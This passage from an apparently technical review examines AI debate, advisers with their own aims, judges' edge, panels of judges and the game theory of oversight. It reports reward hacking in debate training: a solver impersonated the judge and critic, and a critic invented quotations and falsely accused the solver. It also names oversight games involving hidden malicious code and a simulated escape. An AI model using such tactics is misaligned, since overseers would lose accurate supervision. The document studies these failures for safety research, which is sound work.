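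The theorem also uses a stricter form of regret, called swap regret, which is measured separately within each group of cases that received the same prediction from the parties. The predictions have no swap regret if, within each group, no model available to either party would have had a lower error than that prediction. Under the weak learning condition, predictions with no swap regret for either party are at least as accurate as the best joint model.

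The proof considers one group at a time, and the prediction is constant within each group. If a joint model did better than that constant prediction, the condition would give one of the parties a model that also did better, so the predictions would have swap regret after all. To reach such predictions, each party keeps its own swap regret low while taking account of the other's last prediction. Given enough rounds, the parties must nearly agree in at least one, and their predictions in that round have low swap regret for both. The error cannot rise much after that round.

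For linear models whose outputs never exceed *C* in size (with *C* at least 1/2), the condition holds with *w*(γ) = γ²/(16*C*²). If *C* is 1 and the joint model beats the constant by 0.1, at least one party can beat it alone by 0.0006. Each party's advantage alone can therefore be much smaller than the joint advantage, and Collina and colleagues show that no guarantee can improve on the order of γ². Progress can also be slow. For two ideal Bayesian reasoners and linear models, the bound on the excess error shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

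The condition fails when the evidence is informative only in combination. Suppose each party sees one random bit, and the label is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Each bit alone gives no information about the label, so both parties predict 1/2 and agree at once, although they could be right every time if they combined their bits. An oversight team would be in this position if the flaw were a mismatch between a program's code and its specification, and one reviewer saw only the code while another saw only the specification. Collina and colleagues prove that any approach of this kind needs the condition. Wherever it fails, both parties can make predictions that have no swap regret but that a joint model can still beat.

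Even when the condition holds, collecting each party's best prediction once may not be enough. In another example, one party sees only noise, and the other sees a signal mixed with the same noise. Subtracting the noise from the mixture would recover the signal. But the first party's best prediction is always the same constant, so the second party can't use it to remove the noise.

The results assume that both parties take part honestly, so the theorem does not cover an adviser who wants the user to reach the wrong answer. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a capable AI system might steer the exchange towards its own ends.

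### Competition between misaligned advisers

A related paper, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025), studies advisers with their own aims. A user must choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several advisers know more, and each has a utility function that scores every combination of action and state between 0 and 1. No adviser has to share the user's utility function, but the paper requires approximate market alignment, which means that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility on every combination.

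The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each biased towards its own company's drugs. If every drug has one maker and every maker has a model, the biases cancel in the average. They no longer cancel if the best treatment is no drug. With three models that each add a bonus of 0.3 for their own company's drug, the average overvalues every prescription by 0.1. The constant can offset half of that, which leaves ε = 0.05.

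Market alignment directly assumes that a good mixture exists, so as stated it is not a weak learning condition. For finite sets of actions and states, however, the minimax theorem shows that it is equivalent to one, though the paper's own proof does not use this inference. Market alignment holds with error ε exactly when, for every change in the distribution of outcomes, at least one adviser gains no less than the user's gain minus 2ε. Any change that benefits the user by more than 2ε therefore also benefits at least one adviser, possibly a different one for each change, just as every weighting in boosting has some rule with an edge.

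Each adviser commits to a policy for conversations, and the user responds to the policies as well as possible. The main result is that in every equilibrium the user comes within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser could offer. If the user fell short by more than that, some adviser would gain by switching to the perfectly aligned policy, so the advisers would not be in equilibrium. In the example with the three drug companies, the loss is at most 0.1.

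The argument works only if the effect of switching does not depend on which adviser switches. Collina and colleagues prove the result for two such settings. In one, a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user the best action, and the user would follow that advice whoever gave it. In the other, the user evaluates all the advisers beforehand and consults only the most useful one. They also prove a weaker bound for a user who reports beliefs truthfully and is more likely to choose better actions, but does not always choose the best one.

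A bias that all the advisers share breaks the guarantee, because no weighted average removes it. Adding advisers helps if their errors are independent and average to zero. With ten actions and ten states, the paper's bound requires 415 such advisers to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Even then, the user could lose up to 0.2. Models trained on similar data by similar methods are unlikely to have independent errors.

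Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures come closer to a user than single models do. They created 100 advisers by rewording a language model's instructions, and compared their scores on 1,000 ethical scenarios with the same model's scores under the original instructions. The best weighted average had 52 percent less squared error than the best single adviser. On film ratings, with average human ratings as the target, the reduction was 71 percent, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser. These figures are average errors, whereas ε is the largest error on any combination of action and state. A mixture can match a user well on average and still be far off on the outcome an adviser wants to bring about. The proof relaxes the requirement on ε slightly, since it needs the match only for outcomes that occur in equilibrium or under the perfectly aligned policy.

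In small simulated games with up to six advisers, the user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and usually rose as more advisers joined. The simulations computed the equilibria directly, which would be infeasible for real language models. The theorem also assumes that the user knows every adviser's policy and draws correct conclusions from what each one says. If a persuasive adviser can mislead the user, that assumption fails, even if the advisers' interests balance perfectly.

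## Does the judge keep its edge under training pressure?

Like ordinary debate, prover-estimator debate ends with a judge. Both games reward honesty only if the judge favours true claims over false ones often enough, and keeps doing so as the debaters learn what persuades it. Several teams have measured this, some by training debaters against a fixed judge and others by showing debates to people and models.

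### Measuring the edge

If a judge picks between a true answer and a false one, its edge is its accuracy minus one half. In most recent experiments, one model instead proposes a solution and the judge accepts or rejects it. Right and wrong solutions are then rarely equally common, so a judge with no edge can be right more than half the time. In an example from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), 60.8 percent of the solutions were right, so a judge that accepted every solution would score 60.8 percent. With equal total weight on right and wrong solutions, the same judge would score 50 percent.

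One measure that avoids the problem is Youden's J, the share of right solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. When right and wrong solutions have equal total weight, accuracy is 1/2 + J/2, so the edge on that weighting is J/2. Another is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts TP right and FP wrong solutions, and rejects FN right and TN wrong ones, then

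MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81 percent, but J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which gives an edge of 0.25. The MCC is about 0.53.

These figures are all averages over one collection of cases, whereas boosting requires an edge on every weighting of them. An average can hide large differences between cases. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings of a strong critic with a weaker judge, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. In two other pairings, recall fell to 0.564 and 0.522 when the critic was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But an opponent who could shift the weight onto those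 questions would leave the judge at about chance.

In debate, the judge's edge also depends on how well the honest debater adapts its arguments to the case. Measurements during training are the most informative, because by then the debaters have shifted towards arguments the judge handles badly. But they cover only the weightings that a particular training run reached.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

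Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Each debater had to defend an assigned answer to a two-choice reading question, and that answer was wrong half the time. Because the debaters could not learn to choose the true answer, the experiment tested the judge's accuracy but not whether training produces honesty.

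Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the debater choose. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the training reward. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each round of the game ran as follows:

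1. Alice reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, he may use at most 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

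Alice and Bob were one model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with two different prompts. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. It could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the judge alone and, separately, with an automatic check of her answers.

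| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Correlation of the judge's verdicts with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily during training |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by counting several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts and compared them with three runs of the judge alone and one run with true answers.

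The results after the peak are stronger evidence. With the judge alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with debate her accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Developers who lack true answers cannot see the peak, so they cannot know when to stop.

In the transcripts, when Alice had no opponent, she hacked the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, writing in an authoritative tone, and sometimes declaring the problem flawed. The impersonation appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions 30 percent of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Over the same run, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

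A trick like impersonation works on any problem, whereas a mathematical method works only on some. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, judge hacking began sooner. The reward from true answers also generalised to new problems less well than the reward from the judge. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than doing mathematics correctly. This supports the pessimist's concern about errors that follow a pattern.

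With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the same tricks, though she still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won him a majority of the verdicts. Kenton and colleagues cannot fully explain why debate protects the judge.

They also told Alice in her prompt to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak, apparently because she could win more easily by solving the problem. The optimistic view predicts this recovery wherever the judge has an edge, but the test is mild because a model can drop an instruction much more easily than a goal it acquired in training.

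### Critics that exploit the judge

Bob has as much reason to exploit the judge as Alice does. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, their length swayed the judge, and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

The word limit preserved the judge's edge by restricting what the opponent could do. It resembles boosting's cap on how much weight one case may receive, though this comparison is an inference. Both weaken the opponent so that a guarantee might hold. The limit also restricts an honest critic, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game.

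Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found more judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose in that experiment even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Both can happen because this kind of training compares a solver's attempts at a problem with one another. The solver can still learn mathematics from a judge that rejects nearly everything, as long as the judge rejects right solutions a little less often than wrong ones. If the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90 to 30 percent for right solutions and from 50 to 10 percent for wrong ones, J falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but right solutions still get more reward.

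Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already largely solve and judge. They made the task harder by limiting the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so both players still had skills to learn. A critic that has little left to learn about finding errors can improve mostly by becoming more persuasive. However, neither experiment isolates this cause, and the two teams' models and training methods also differed.

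A weaker judge makes the problem worse. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accused her of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Its verdicts tracked the truth best when Alice could reply to Bob, less well with Bob's critique alone, and worst with no debate.

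With the weak judge and the extra round, Alice was nearly as accurate as she was with the normal judge and a critique. The correlation between verdicts and truth fell at about the same rate in both settings, though it started lower with the weak judge. Debate therefore slowed the loss of the judge's edge but did not necessarily stop it. With the normal judge, the extra round gave no advantage.

Another experiment suggests that the honest side is limited by how well it can convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time using the true answers. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because they seldom changed.

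### When a critic gives the judge an edge

If the difficulty is passing on knowledge, debate should help only when the critic knows more than the judge and the judge uses the critic's reports properly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found this pattern in debates between models not specially trained to debate. A strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed.

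The table combines results from the paper and the same researchers' later post, which added mathematics. Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong solutions equal total weight, so the judge's edge rises when balanced accuracy does. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in balanced accuracy over consultancy | Judge checked for itself: consultancy → debate |
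|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 13.1 points | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 14.3 points | 99% → 98% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Maths | 6.3 points | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Maths | 5.8 points | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 1.1 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | 2.3 points (not significant) | Not reported |
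| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.7 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the paper's five pairings on code and logic, debate helped in the three where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Debate is often justified on the grounds that checking solutions is easier than producing them, but every debater was better at checking, so this advantage does not predict where debate works. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and each critic came from the same developer as its judge, so the two may miss the same errors.

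Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejection rate for right solutions barely changed. Rejecting more wrong solutions is more valuable for training than accepting more right ones, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed reasoning.

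The conclusion also depends on the baseline. On mathematics, gpt-oss judges scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy on macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally. A judge that saw only the solution, without any argument for it, scored 0.750. In this case, debate only undid the harm of one-sided advocacy.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, although they helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. Training may explain the discrepancy. The critics in the tests without training seldom invented objections, so rebuttals had little to expose, whereas the trained Bob bluffed routinely.

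It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained along with the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Instead of training a model, the group sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that a weaker judge scored best for their side. On a set of programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critique to each solution removed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques brought almost no further improvement.

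Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic not trained alongside Alice did no better than the judge alone. Alice's impersonation spread from one question to all the others. Sampling cannot reproduce a habit that spreads this way, and an adaptive critic may matter most against such habits. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions, and the group considers its result on critic selection inconclusive.

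### Human judges and model judges

Debate is meant to help people supervise AI systems, and Carro and colleagues tested it on 507 people in five experiments. Participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued unopposed for one statement, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

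The percentages in the main experiment correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but with so few people, the final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Debate therefore moved people towards the truth, but it is unclear whether they ended up more accurate than a coin flip on claims of this kind. Confident judges did better. Across this experiment and the group discussions, 74 percent of participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right.

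Carro and colleagues found no consistent gain from debate for model judges. When the judges were assigned no belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the relevant facts already, so they had less to gain.

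The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy across both groups fell only slightly, from 52.3 to 50.8 percent. Judges with a true belief improved from 91.4 to 93.4 percent, but those with a false belief got worse, from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. So although the average was near one half, a dishonest debater would beat the judges with a false belief more than nine times out of ten. Some of these judges may just have been following the instruction to hold that belief.

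None of the debaters in this study had trained against the judges, and each defended an assigned statement. So Carro and colleagues describe their results as evidence about average cases, not about the worst claims an adversary could reach.

### Whether more judges restore the edge

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges and found only modest gains from voting. Groups that voted after reading a debate were right 62.5 percent of the time, or 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more, compared with 61.3 percent for individuals in the same data. Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy.

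Expanding model panels from three judges to seven brought no significant gain. The mix of models mattered more. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in panels made up of copies of one model.

In the uniform panels, judges tended to join the majority, and outnumbered judges with a true belief gave way more often than outnumbered judges with a false one. In the mixed panels, the reverse was true. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the models alone.

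Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the errors of different companies' models coincide. Nine models from seven companies read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The most common label among 100 human readers served as the truth. Individual models were right about 68 percent of the time. If *k* judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth

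*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)φ]

independent votes. The factor in brackets also appeared in the formula for the variance of a jury's votes. Kohli measured φ = 0.391, so nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many similar judges a developer adds, the total cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

If nine judges vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right 68 percent of the time, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time. With three labels, the wrong votes often split between the two incorrect ones, and Kohli's simulation of independent voting gave 94 percent. The real panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and its best single member on 71.8 percent.

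A simple model, not from Kohli's paper, shows how correlation between judges' errors removes the benefit. Let *q* be the chance that a judge is right on a given question, and let judges vote independently given *q*. If *q* is 0.68 on every question, the judges' errors are independent. Suppose instead that *q* varies, exceeding any value *x* on a fraction (1 − *x*)^0.47 of the questions. Its average is still 0.68, but two judges' errors now have a correlation of about 0.40. The model's predictions come close to Kohli's measurements.

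| | Independent judges | Model with correlated judges | Kohli's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of nine right (for the panel, most common vote right) | 87% | 71% | 72.0% |
| All nine right | 3% | 30% | 29% |
| All nine wrong | Less than 0.01% | 5% | 5.1% |

In this model, even an unlimited number of judges would be right only on the questions where *q* exceeds one half, about 72 percent of the total. On the other 28 percent, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more certain.

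Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two companies, and a panel with the best model from each company was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. With one exception, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap to independent voting, even when they used the true labels to weight the judges. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on another.

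Higher accuracy did not make the models' votes independent either. On a test that asked which of two replies was better, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time but was worth only two independent votes. The human readers' labels were worth four to six by a comparable estimate, which supports including people on a panel. Some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human majority determined the correct answers. But even on the clearest items, where at least 80 percent of the readers agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes.

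Developers cannot detect an error that all supervisors share by looking for disagreement among them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains why this is so when supervisors supply numerical labels. If the true value for a case were higher and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would not change. Developers cannot distinguish these two situations using any number of cases whose true answers are unknown, so they need at least a few answers that they know to be right.

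Li and Cai also prove that a supervisor's average error does not determine what a student model learns from it. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest mistakes. Their results concern students that learn linearly from labels, a much simpler process than debate training. But they are consistent with Alice's impersonation of the judge, where the damage came from an error that was easy to learn and worked everywhere.

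### Larger gaps between judge and debater

In most of these experiments the judge was only moderately weaker than the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If the overseer's rating in a particular game is *E*_G and the adversary's is *E*_H, the overseer wins with probability

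1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

Each model received one rating as overseer and another as adversary in each of four games. An overseer wins 50 percent of the time against an adversary with an equal rating, and about 9 percent of the time when rated 400 points lower. The researchers related these ratings to the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply.

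Whether the overseer or the adversary gained more from general ability depended on the game. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In a game where the adversary hides a malicious function in a computer program, the adversary gained more, mainly because stronger models more often wrote programs that worked. Engels and colleagues recommend games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and also gains more from added ability.

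They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each succeed 80 percent of the time give a total of only 51 percent. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
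| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (villagers try to identify a hidden killer) | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape of an AI system from a company | 9.4% |

Debate does best, but a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The calculation compares a single debate across the whole gap with other options, so the single debate's success rate can be at most 51.7 percent, an edge of no more than 0.017 over guessing. The number of rounds boosting needs grows with the inverse square of the edge, so it would need about 35 times as many rounds as with an edge of 0.1.

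These estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a summary of the paper by its first authors, Subhash, Josh and David, reports that the tested models' ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of less than 300 points. It puts the success rate in these games close to zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points. The debaters were also following prompts and had not been trained against their judges. The flat line for debaters may therefore be too optimistic, since Alice and Bob both became much better at swaying a fixed judge once they were trained to win.

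## Can training reach an equilibrium when the moves are sentences?

In training, Alice and Bob both became better at winning, but two players can keep improving against each other without approaching an equilibrium. The theorems in favour of debate describe equilibrium play. For them to apply, an equilibrium has to exist, training has to find it in a feasible time, and developers have to deploy the equilibrium strategy rather than some other product of the same training run.

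### When an equilibrium exists

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games in which each player has a finite number of moves. Any language model with a limit on output length meets this condition. For example, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 2,048 tokens allow about 10¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible messages. Because this number is finite, an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists.

If there is no limit on the available moves, the game may have no equilibrium. *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) illustrates this with a game called "guess the larger number", in which two players each pick a natural number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution over numbers Alice announces, Bob can name a number that will almost certainly be larger than hers, and Alice can do the same to Bob. The player who commits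 first therefore loses nearly every time, even if they choose their number at random.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that this kind of structure is the only obstacle in a broad class of win-or-lose games, those with finite VC dimension. Finite VC dimension means that there is a limit to how many of the opponent's moves one player can meet with every possible pattern of wins and losses. In such a game, the minimax theorem holds for the game and every smaller game inside it if and only if the game contains no endless "larger number" contest, in which each player has an infinite list of moves and the result depends only on who picks the later item.

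A debate whose judge always favours the longer argument would be a contest of this type. In the early runs by Kenton and colleagues, Bob's critiques kept growing until the researchers imposed a word limit. A limit restores the equilibrium, but with such a judge, both sides in that equilibrium write as much as they can, whether or not they are right. The existence of an equilibrium is therefore not evidence that equilibrium play is honest.

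A game can also have a value that no strategy achieves. In another example from the same paper, Alice picks a natural number and Bob wins only if he picks the same one. If Alice chooses at random from the numbers up to 1,000, she wins at least 99.9 percent of the time, and a larger range is always better. But no distribution wins with certainty, because each one gives some number a positive probability. A debater who hides one flaw in an argument of *N* steps, against a critic who can check only one step, is in a similar position, because a longer argument always helps.

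Even a tiny game can have no equilibrium if the players must use deterministic strategies. Suppose a debater hides a flaw in the left or right half of an argument, and a critic has time to check only one half. The critic wins if it checks the half with the flaw. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. If the critic always checks the left half, the debater does best to hide the flaw in the right half. The critic then does better by switching to the right, the debater by switching to the left, and so on forever. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each half with probability 1/2, in which case the critic wins half the time.

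A neural network that always gives the same output for the same input can't play that equilibrium, and Pinot and colleagues proved that deterministic image classifiers have the same problem. A language model that samples its replies can randomise, but only among strategies that its weights can represent together, so a network with just enough capacity to learn one kind of check can't play a mixture of two.

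A mixture of several networks can reach an equilibrium. A model with two billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings. This number is finite, so by von Neumann's theorem the game in which each player picks a network has an equilibrium, but each player may have to draw its network at random from several.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

The regret of multiplicative weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, but the method has to store and update a weight for every move. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* describes a reply as a series of *n* binary choices, with *n* in the hundreds or thousands, which gives *N* = 2ⁿ possible moves. Even a message of 12 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 200 binary choices, so *N* is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is more weights than any computer can store.

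The paper therefore gives the players a best-response oracle, which returns the best move against a given history of the opponent's play. This seems a natural model of a capable AI debater, but it is not enough on its own. Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that no algorithm with such an oracle can guarantee average regret below 1/2 in total time much less than √*N*, even if each oracle call takes a single step. (*Playing Large Games* restates the limit as regret of order √*N* for efficient algorithms, but the theorem is about running time.) A similar bound applies to finding an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game when both players have oracles.

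For the 12-token message, √*N* is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 40,000 years. The oracle still helps, since without one the time grows with *N* itself. Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that comes close to the √*N* limit.

The limit for games comes from a search problem. In the games used to prove it, each call to the oracle returns a move only slightly better than the last, so a player has to approach the best move step by step. A good general method is to try about √*N* random moves, one of which is probably among the best √*N*, and then start from the best of them and reach the top in about √*N* steps.

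The prospects are much better with an oracle that can handle random perturbations. In Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader method, the player adds a random bonus to the total each move would have earned so far and plays the move with the highest sum. The method calls the oracle once per round, and its expected regret after *T* rounds is of order √(*T* ln *N*).

Suppose the critic in the hide-and-check game adds no noise and always checks the half where the flaw has been more often. A debater who knows this can hide the flaw in the other half each time, and the critic loses every round. Checking the better half every time would have won at least half the rounds, so the critic's average regret is at least 1/2. Adding random bonuses to the two totals makes the critic's choice unpredictable whenever the totals are close. The critic could add this noise without the oracle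 in a two-move game, but with 10⁶⁰ moves the oracle has to add it, because the player can't list the moves to give each one a bonus.

The table compares the approximate amount of work each kind of access requires when there are 2²⁰⁰ moves. It omits constant factors, except in the last row.

| What the player can use | Approximate cost | Target |
|---|---|---|
| A stored weight for every move | 10⁶⁰ steps or more | Low average regret |
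| Exact best responses | 10³⁰ steps | Average regret below 1/2 |
| Best responses with random bonuses | 14,000 calls | Average regret of 0.1 |
| A weak learner, as in boosting | 1,520 calls | A correct vote on 1,000 listed cases, with an edge of 0.1 |

Boosting needs the least computation of the methods in the table, even though a weak learner does much less than a best-response oracle, because only one player in the boosting game has an enormous number of options. The booster keeps one weight for each of perhaps a thousand cases and never has to list the possible rules. In debate, both players choose from all possible arguments, so neither has a short list to keep weights on.

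### What a perturbed oracle assumes

The figure of 14,000 calls depends on an oracle that may not exist. Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) point out in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* that in general the Kalai–Vempala method needs to add a separate random bonus to each move's total payoff. An ordinary best-response oracle can't maximise a total that includes these bonuses.

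Their alternative is to add invented opponent moves, in random amounts, to the real history and use an ordinary oracle to find the best response to the combined record. This works if there is a short list of opposing moves such that any two of the player's own moves earn different payoffs against at least one move on the list. With *k* moves on the list and payoffs of 0 or 1, the regret is of order *k*√*T*.

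A list of *k* opposing moves can distinguish at most 2ᵏ moves by their wins and losses, so distinguishing 2²⁰⁰ messages takes a list of at least 200. Bringing the average regret down to 0.1 then takes about four million rounds, again ignoring constants. That would be feasible for short messages, but debate may not have the required structure. The differences that matter most for oversight are flaws that hardly any critic would notice, and two arguments that differ only in such a flaw earn the same payoff against every critic on a short list.

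The oracle also has to be very accurate. In the guarantee by Dudík and colleagues, if the oracle's move falls short of the best total over all past rounds by ε, the average regret can rise by ε. After 10,000 rounds, a shortfall of 0.1 in the total is only 0.00001 per round. A debater whose replies are one percentage point worse than the best ones would fall short by 100 in total. Training may still work in that case, but the bound would guarantee nothing.

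Another approach starts with a few moves and adds more as the players need them. The double oracle algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each player a short list of moves.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only those moves.
3. Ask an oracle for each player's best response to the other's mixture, out of all possible moves.
4. If neither response gains more than ε, stop, because the mixtures form an approximate equilibrium of the full game.
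5. Otherwise, add the responses to the lists and return to step 2.

Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) proved in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* that a variant of this algorithm, in which the players take turns extending their lists, converges even in some games with infinitely many moves. As in Hanneke and colleagues' similar condition, the game must not contain arbitrarily long contests of the "larger number" type, because each player would keep adding a larger number and the algorithm would never stop.

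The worst-case number of iterations is exponential in a measure of the game's complexity, as one would expect from Hazan and Koren's result. Assos and colleagues say that their algorithms often stop far sooner. Variants of double oracle are commonly used to solve large games, so the worst case may be a poor guide to typical games. Nobody has shown whether debate is closer to a typical game or to the worst case.

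### A small experiment with noise

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* also tested whether noise improves real debates. The experiment used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. The debaters could see the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and the quotations they selected. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

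A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge either voted or asked the debaters to continue, and gave the probability that each side was right. The debaters saw these probabilities as their rewards. In the control condition, all three players always chose the most likely next token. The paper compared this with three noisy versions:

- Each debater saw the judge's probability with a random error added, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
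- The debaters sampled their words at a temperature of 0.8, which makes less likely words more common.
- The debaters had both kinds of noise.

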